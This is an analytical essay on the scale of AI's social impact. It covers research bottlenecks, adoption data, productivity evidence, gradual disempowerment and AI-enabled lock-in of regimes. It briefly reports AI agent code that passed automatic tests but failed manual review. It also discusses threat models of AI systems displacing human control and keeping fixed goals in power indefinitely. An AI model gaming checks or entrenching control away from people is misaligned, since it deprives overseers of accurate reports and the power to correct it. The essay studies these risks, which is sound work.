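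A doubling may not lead to a runaway process either. If each twofold improvement in AI made research only 20 per cent faster, while the next improvement was 30 per cent harder to find, progress would slow down even with AI's help. The METR study doesn't yet show which rate is higher, because it covers only the start of the change.

AI's contribution to other sciences is more scattered. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers, with Claude's help, had worked out the structure of vaults built in bacteria-like cells. Vaults are large hollow protein particles, and these had 96 identical parts each. The team also cut purification time from about three days to 90 minutes, a 48-fold gain, but only in one step of one kind of project.

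### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose that purification takes a tenth of a laboratory's time. Making it 48 times faster would speed up the whole project by only about 11 per cent, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

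The first term in the brackets is the time taken by the work that AI doesn't speed up, and the second is the reduced time taken by the work that it does.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI did half of the work instantly, output could only double, but if it did 90 per cent instantly, output could rise tenfold. Beyond a certain point, widening the range of work AI can do therefore matters more than making it faster. AI could also look disappointing for a long time and then have a very large effect once it took over the last few slow tasks.

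Scientists have already met this limit. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. For example, a laboratory that used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test them all might now come up with twenty and test twelve. It would produce 20 per cent more results, but its backlog would grow by eight hypotheses a month. The extra hypotheses can still be useful, because the laboratory can choose the best twelve to test.

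The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a similar problem in software, where human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By the formula, the 26 per cent of research work that Claude leads also cannot explain METR's result alone. If Claude did that part instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (assuming that shares of tasks are also shares of time). A doubling requires AI to also speed up a lot of the work that people still lead.

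Estimates differ on how much faster people must work to double AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast, and doubts an Anthropic estimate that implies something closer to forty times. Under the formula, people's labour accounts for about 63 per cent of the work if the fivefold figure is right, and about 51 per cent if the fortyfold figure is. Most of the rest is presumably time spent waiting for experiments to run.

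The formula can mislead because it assumes that the slow part stays the same. If half of the work is waiting for experiments, unlimited speed on the other half only doubles output. But a researcher who picks experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal* would also cut the waiting by a factor of 2.3, raising the maximum speedup from 2 to 4.6 times. AI can reduce some bottlenecks this way, but it has less power over a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

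### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that bottlenecks of this kind will spread AI's effects over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. The first stage can move very quickly while the other two move slowly.

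One reason is that mistakes can do serious harm. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests, but a study of its use in a hospital found that it missed two thirds of cases. Part of the problem was that it counted a prescription for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but by then the doctor usually suspected sepsis already. Someone has to use the program on real patients to find such a fault, because making the model larger won't reveal it. Hospitals are right to be cautious when they do this.

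Organisations also take time to work out how to use a technology. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power in 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David. Many owners had replaced one large steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

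Narayanan and Kapoor's account is persuasive about hospitals and courts, but it is much more about how fast AI will change society than about how much it can. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so someone could accept their whole account and still expect AI to change society more by 2060 than smartphones did. Their disagreement with the argument that AI is different because it does the work itself is mainly over how suddenly the change will come and whether people will keep control of it.

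The experience of AI laboratories is harder to reconcile with the view that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic needs no regulator's approval to have Claude run an experiment, and its staff know the tools unusually well. The share of research that Claude led there grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If research is both the easiest work to hand over and the work that improves AI, progress could speed up well before hospitals have rewritten their procedures. AI might also make its own adoption easier. Factory owners had to tear out shafts and belts to use electricity properly, whereas a company can have an AI agent rewrite the old software that hinders adoption. How much this would help is still guesswork, and it would not shorten the time needed to pass laws.

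### As big as the internet, and only that big

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, who tracks the industry in a presentation called *AI eats the world*, takes a middle position. He thinks AI is as big a change as the internet or the smartphone, but no bigger. The computer industry has gone through such a shift every ten or fifteen years, from mainframes to personal computers, then to the web and to phones. Each time, people expected everything to change, a few giant companies rose, and after a while people stopped finding the technology remarkable. Automatic lifts, which replaced lift attendants, became ordinary in the same way, and people now just call them lifts.

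History supports this as a first guess, since most technologies billed as bigger than the internet, such as the Segway scooter, have not been. But people did the thinking in those past shifts, so they are weak evidence about a shift in which machines do some of it. A second difficulty, which Evans concedes, is that nobody knows how capable AI models can get, because there is no theory that predicts it. Engineers in 2007 knew roughly what a phone could become because batteries, screens and radio networks obey well-understood physics.

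If the limits of AI are unknown, as that concession implies, Evans has no grounds for treating "only that big" as a ceiling on what it can do. The phrase may still describe the most likely outcome, and the forecasters gave the highest odds to AI having about as much effect as the internet.

### The case for evolution

ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* goes further and doubts that AI will match the impact of electricity or even the internet. Part of its argument is that AI builds on old ideas, since the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s and machine learning from the 1950s. It attributes AI's recent usefulness to internet training data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing, not to a fundamental breakthrough. It also argues that, for most consumers, moving from an offline world to a mobile, social internet was a far bigger change than moving from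 Google search to AI prompts.

Gradual development is little guide to the size of a technology's eventual effect. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and engineers gradually improved it for more than a century while it helped to remake the world. The comparison with Google search is fair for someone who uses AI only to look things up, but it leaves out the programmer whose program AI wrote and the mathematician whose open problem AI solved.

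The essay is more convincing when it says that AI alone cannot grow food, build roads or fix plumbing. Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates that knowledge work is about half of the American economy. If AI could speed up only that half, then by the bottleneck formula output could at most double.

A doubling would still be enormous by the standards of earlier technology. In its best nine years, information technology raised American output per hour by about an extra 14 per cent. AI could equal that by making half of the economy's work only about a third faster. This assumes that customers want all the extra legal briefs, software and market research, and the gain would be smaller if they don't. Still, the comparison suggests that AI could match information technology's effect on productivity without doing any physical work.

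### Any use and heavy use

AI has found users faster than personal computers or the internet did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2025) report in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, 19.7 per cent used a personal computer three years after the first IBM PC went on sale, and 30.1 per cent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The share of American employees who use AI at work doubled from 20 to 40 per cent in two years, according to Anthropic (2025).

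Part of this lead exists because people already had smartphones and internet access, the expensive part of distribution. A family that wanted an IBM PC in 1981 had to spend well over a thousand dollars, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free within a minute.

People counted as AI users also vary widely in how much they use it. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, workers spent 5.7 per cent of their total working hours using generative AI, which averages a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe each Sunday and someone who supervises software agents all day each count as one user. The argument from AI's work depends on the second kind of user becoming common, which is hard to judge from counts that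 include any use.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that generative AI saved American workers 1.6 per cent of their hours by August 2025, and may have raised productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared. That would be slightly under half a percentage point a year, or about a third of what information technology contributed at its peak. This is respectable for such a young technology, since computers took decades to add much to growth. The estimate relies on workers' reports of the time they saved and assumes they used that time productively.

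People's reports of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* adds that code from an AI agent often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The models have improved a great deal since, and the slowdown surely doesn't apply to the tools of late 2026. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution about the seven hours a week that scientists report saving.

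Even early AI tools helped with some other kinds of work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Novices improved much more than experienced agents, who already knew most of what the assistant suggested. The developers in METR's trial were experts working on programs they knew well, which may be why the tools of the time slowed them down.

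The newest evidence is also the most uneven across industries. METR's estimate for late 2026 is that AI roughly doubles the pace at which a leading AI company improves its models. No measurement of a hospital, school or building firm shows a gain close to that size. If the benefits stay in a few industries that already use AI heavily, the bottleneck formula implies a modest gain for the whole economy.

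### A wedding in New England

People outside those industries may hardly have noticed. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) describes taking a few weeks off to get married and finding that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert used it to search the web and make a pretty seating chart. Family, food and transport were much as they had been before ChatGPT. The industrial revolutions, by contrast, gave ordinary people cheap clothing, better lamps, indoor plumbing and bicycles.

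The observation comes from only one wedding, and Lambert's friends presumably include few call-centre workers who have lost their jobs. But it fits the figures on heavy use and points to a real difference between AI and smartphones. Smartphones change daily life because people use them directly, while AI's largest benefits may reach people indirectly, for example through a drug that a family doctor prescribes. Lambert doubts that patients would credit an AI company for such a drug. A survey that asked people how much AI had changed their lives could therefore miss much of its effect.

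Lambert expects AI to take about fifty years to spread, and thinks that an average American's home, appliances and relationships may look much the same at the end of that period. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's expectation that scientific and engineering progress will compound for decades. If every technology people use improves faster because of AI, their homes should look rather different by then.

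Lambert worries about a parallel with Engels' pause, the period from 1790 to 1840 when British output per person grew quickly while working-class wages stagnated. A weaver in 1830 could have truthfully said that steam power had done nothing for weavers, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would never do much for anyone. Similarly, Lambert's account is good evidence of what AI had changed by 2026 but poor evidence of what it can change.

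## How lasting change and human control bear on the judgement

Knowing how much AI will change society is enough to guess what daily life will be like in 2060, but deciding what to do about AI now also requires knowing how long the change will last and whether people can alter it by acting beforehand. A weaver in 1830 who knew how much steam power would change the world would still have had little idea what to do about it.

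### Large, lasting and steerable

In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by fixing the gauge, the distance between the rails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this episode to show how one decision can bind a whole industry. The choice of gauge has lasted, and people at the time plainly controlled it, but it made little difference to most people's lives. Electricity has also lasted and made an enormous difference, but it is hard to say what anyone could have done in its early days to improve its effects today.

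Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, used the example of electricity to criticise a popular argument for working on AI, which holds that the long-run future matters most, that technology will change it greatly, and that AI will probably change it more than other technologies will. Garfinkel largely accepted these claims but denied that they make AI a good way to influence the future. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today could probably have done little about it. That kind of influence requires an outcome that is not yet settled, that will last, and that people can recognise in advance as good or bad.

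The campaign against the slave trade, which British abolitionists organised in 1787, may be the best counterexample from those years. Its supporters could foresee the lasting good it did, and it was connected to industrialisation because slavery supplied the mills with cotton. But the abolitionists did not need to understand steam engines, so even this case suggests that the best opportunity in a technological revolution may lie outside the technology.

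People's influence over a change can easily matter more than its size. The expert panel's forecasts implied that AI's expected impact was about 14 times the internet's. But if people had only a twentieth as much chance of steering AI as of steering the internet, and both changes lasted equally long, an hour spent trying to steer the internet would achieve more than an hour spent on AI.

The largest change AI might bring may not be the best one to work on. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI's earlier effects are easier to predict than its later ones, and that only people alive before those earlier effects happen can shape them. For example, AI might change how people find information and reach agreements before it can improve itself without help. If that change went well, societies would be better prepared for the next. Forethought concedes that earlier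 changes will tend to be smaller, so the case for working on them depends on whether being easier to influence makes up for the lower stakes.

### Why governments and companies have needed people

AI might also change how much control people have over everything else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has roughly five premises:

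1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Earlier technologies, including phones and the internet, left that dependence in place.
3. AI could do most of the work instead, including the work of officials and soldiers.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to let it.
5. Votes, laws and property will protect people much less once nobody needs their work.

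If all five hold, people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions that govern their lives.

Governments that need skilled workers have a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxpayers, so they have less need to listen to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive when a government loses one kind of dependence on its citizens, but it isn't evidence that they could survive the loss of every kind.

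The premise about earlier technologies has the best support. Wages and other payments for work have stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, while the country adopted electricity, cars, computers and the internet. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. The mobile-money service M-PESA needed shopkeepers to hand out cash, and a government facing protesters with smartphones still needed soldiers willing to stop them.

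Whether AI will be different depends on how much of the remaining work it can do, and it may be unable to do physical work for a long time. Competition could then push companies to hand work over to AI even if nobody wants the result. A company that has a manager approve every purchase may lose business to one that lets AI decide in a second. If it replaces the manager with AI to survive, its customers' incomes depend a little less on work.

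Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable. This could happen even in a highly productive economy, because people with no claim on the output would not benefit from it.

Norms that ruined the people who held them used to die out with those people. Hanson thinks this cultural safeguard has already weakened, and AI could weaken it further if it can produce and spread ideas even when no human community thrives by holding them.

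### Who would still own, tax and vote

American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors had taken over their work. People who expect AI to do the same to workers sometimes mention this, though workers, unlike horses, can own machines and vote on how to tax them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases its main objection on that difference. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If the wages stay high, people can tax them. According to the essay, the likely result is that a few people hold extreme wealth and power, not that everyone loses power. The essay gives a rough guess that everyone losing power in a world where AI does what its makers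 intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

The objection depends on whether the government redistributes the gains from AI. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units, workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then triples output to 300, but the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. Workers now earn 30, half as much as before, and owners receive 270. A 50 per cent tax on the owners would raise 135, more than twice what workers earned before. Everyone could be much better off, but only if the government collects the tax and hands out the money.

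Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on government payments, the problem moves from the economy to the state. People who once paid for the government would depend on it, and a government that doesn't need their taxes loses one reason to care what they think. Still, governments already treat pensioners rather well, although most pensioners have stopped working. Pensioners vote in large numbers, but they also have working children and a claim based on earlier work, so they are only partial evidence that votes are enough to protect people who don't work.

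Owning capital may not keep humans in control either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares human owners to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. British landowners kept their estates while much of the country's wealth and power passed to people in industry and finance. The comparison supports the idea that human owners could lose relative influence, but many landowners stayed very comfortable for generations, and some bought railway shares.

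The objection from ownership counters the claim that every human being will lose power, but it does little to show that people without shares will keep theirs. If a few hundred owners and officials decided everything, nearly everyone would have lost power. Whether a few people keep power or no one does matters mainly for remedies, because those few could agree to share it, while there might be no one in charge of AI systems that had drifted away from everyone's interests.

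Jedlička thinks the story portrays people as far too passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions, so they may adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.

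This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, at least early on. But the machine-breakers lost, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would be most effective before AI could replace the people resisting. Early resistance might be enough if people noticed the danger in time and used their strength to win lasting rights instead of a few more years in their old jobs.

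### Regimes that could outlast their founders

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that people could not reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue more broadly that advanced AI could keep a set of goals in power for millions of years. Dictatorships have ended because dictators die, successors want other things, officials turn disloyal or foreign armies invade. An institution run by AI could avoid the first three problems. It could store its founding goals exactly, keep copies in many places and consult an old copy whenever a newer one seemed to have strayed.

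An institution can correct errors in a digital rule by comparing copies of it. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption over some period, and always follows the majority. It goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. More copies and frequent repairs reduce the risk further. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and comparing them would not reveal a mistake that all three contained from the start.

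The argument rests on several large assumptions. AI must be able to do everything needed to keep an institution in power, including research and defence. Its makers must know how to give it lasting goals, which current methods cannot guarantee. The institution must be strong enough that no rival can defeat it, either because one power has won or because the leading powers have agreed on it. Finally, somebody must want an institution that lasts this way. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability would be feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it will happen or would be good.

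Sceptics usually reply that very few human choices have lasted even for centuries, an argument Garfinkel set out in 2018. Major religions are the clearest exceptions. Even when a choice lasts, people can rarely judge beforehand what would be good once the world has changed. For example, a property rule written in 1500 would not help to settle questions about software.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks against AI making a regime last, because every past regime relied on people who aged and disagreed. A stronger objection is that it is hard to know what to preserve. This is a reason not to try to make anything detailed permanent, but someone overconfident could still try.

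Electricity is also "practically irreversible" in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, but it lasts because nearly everyone wants to keep it, whereas a locked-in regime could last even if nearly everyone wanted to end it. Phones and the internet didn't make that possible, because a government that used them to watch its citizens still needed people to make arrests.

### Which past technologies to count

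Comparing AI with phones and the internet uses the past as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such guesses. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The added numbers stop the rule from giving 0 or 100 per cent after only a few cases. The table uses the rule to estimate the chance that a technology sets off a change as large as the farming or industrial revolution.

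| Past cases | Number of cases | Set off such a change | Guess for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication technologies | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| General purpose technologies | 24 | 4 | 19% |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The eight communication technologies are writing, printing, the telegraph, the telephone, radio, television, the internet and the smartphone. The 24 general purpose technologies come from a list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar in *Economic Transformations* (2005). In the table, four of them count as causes of the two revolutions: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system. Historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so another person could reasonably count two or six.

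The same invention therefore gets a 10 or 75 per cent chance, depending on what one calls it. The last row is also circular, since farming and industry are on the list only because they changed society so much. We can use them to judge how large a revolution is, but not how likely AI is to start one.

A better way to choose between past cases is to ask why they turned out as they did. Printing and radio are good guides to AI as a source of information and persuasion, since they too affected society by changing what people read and heard. General purpose technologies are better guides to AI as a tool that businesses have to reorganise around. The farming and industrial revolutions become relevant if AI can greatly expand the amount of research the world does, because both increased the population, and some of the additional people invented things. So the choice of past cases depends on what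 AI can do, which the comparison was meant to help settle.

None of the three groups includes a case in which institutions stopped needing human work. This is some evidence that such a change is hard to bring about, but it also means that base rates are of little help in predicting what would follow.

### Who has to prove what

People often respond to large claims about AI by saying that they need very good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out how good it needs to be. He thinks a claim sounds too wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, "My startup will be the next Google" sounds wild because almost no startup becomes anything like Google.

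In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in history. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that people alive today come very early in such a history, and that the turning point could reasonably fall within the next 1,000 centuries, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000. That is still less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's estimate, which therefore needs further support. Some of that support is unrelated to AI. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, though Karnofsky does not work out how much this raises the chance.

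World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden jump seem unlikely. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up. Karnofsky cites, with reservations, a projection of this longer trend in which growth becomes explosive by some point between 2043 and 2065.

Projections like this have a poor record. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 how quickly coal production was doubling. He extended the trend to human thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025, but the world economy has not grown that way.

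The disagreement is therefore partly about which period of history to rely on. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between new ideas and the bottlenecks that hold them up. It stalls if the bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if the ideas grow faster. Past growth fits each of these paths for some period, so we can't use it to choose among them.

On one view, people who expect AI to transform society carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must argue that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run patterns in history hold, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. If each claim independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, all three together would have a 34 per cent chance. But AI could transform society even if not all three are true. For example, it could end a government's dependence on its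 citizens' work while economic growth stayed ordinary. People who expect the next fifty years to look like the past fifty also rely on a view of history, and should have to defend it.

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the claim. A neighbour who says your house will burn down this year needs very strong evidence, but you can sensibly buy fire insurance knowing only that houses sometimes burn.

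### Preparing early and recovering well

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want governments and companies to prepare now for AI that compresses a century of technological progress into ten years. They illustrate the danger by imagining the last century sped up tenfold, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so societies could not rely on trial and error. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, might be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

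Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, recommend building resilience instead. They want societies to be able to absorb many kinds of shocks through stronger computer security, a free press, reports of AI failures and governments with enough technical staff to understand them. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and recommend funding research on how people use AI and what goes wrong. They think policymakers shouldn't rely on probabilities of catastrophe, because nobody has a sound way to estimate them.

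The best objection to preparing for the extreme case is that some preparations do harm if it never happens. Suppose a precaution uses resources worth 1 unit whatever happens, and would avert half of a 1,000-unit loss in a catastrophe. It is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 500. But if it also does 5 units of harm when there is no catastrophe, perhaps by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies, the chance has to be above about 1 in 84. No forecaster can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would make societies more fragile, because one failure could then affect everybody and fewer outsiders could work on defences.

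Resilience has the opposite weakness, because it works only if there is a chance to recover. A hospital that finds a fault in its software can go back to the old system, but citizens who have lost their influence over the state can't regain it as easily. Resilience also depends on institutions that AI might weaken. If gradual disempowerment is a real risk, the press, courts and voters who are supposed to correct mistakes could lose the power to do so before anyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

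*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents this as less worrying, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That is a fair point about visible problems, but climate change has been both slow and visible, and countries have still found it hard to act together.

The two policies overlap more than their supporters' forecasts do. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and want many parties to keep access to the best AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration. Both pairs would give governments more expertise and better ways of making decisions. They disagree about measures that are useful only if AI advances very quickly, such as writing laws now for property claims in space.

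Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would be useful under either policy, including AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also track the share of their revenue that comes from taxing people's work. If that share began to fall quickly, voters would have a warning while they still had bargaining power.
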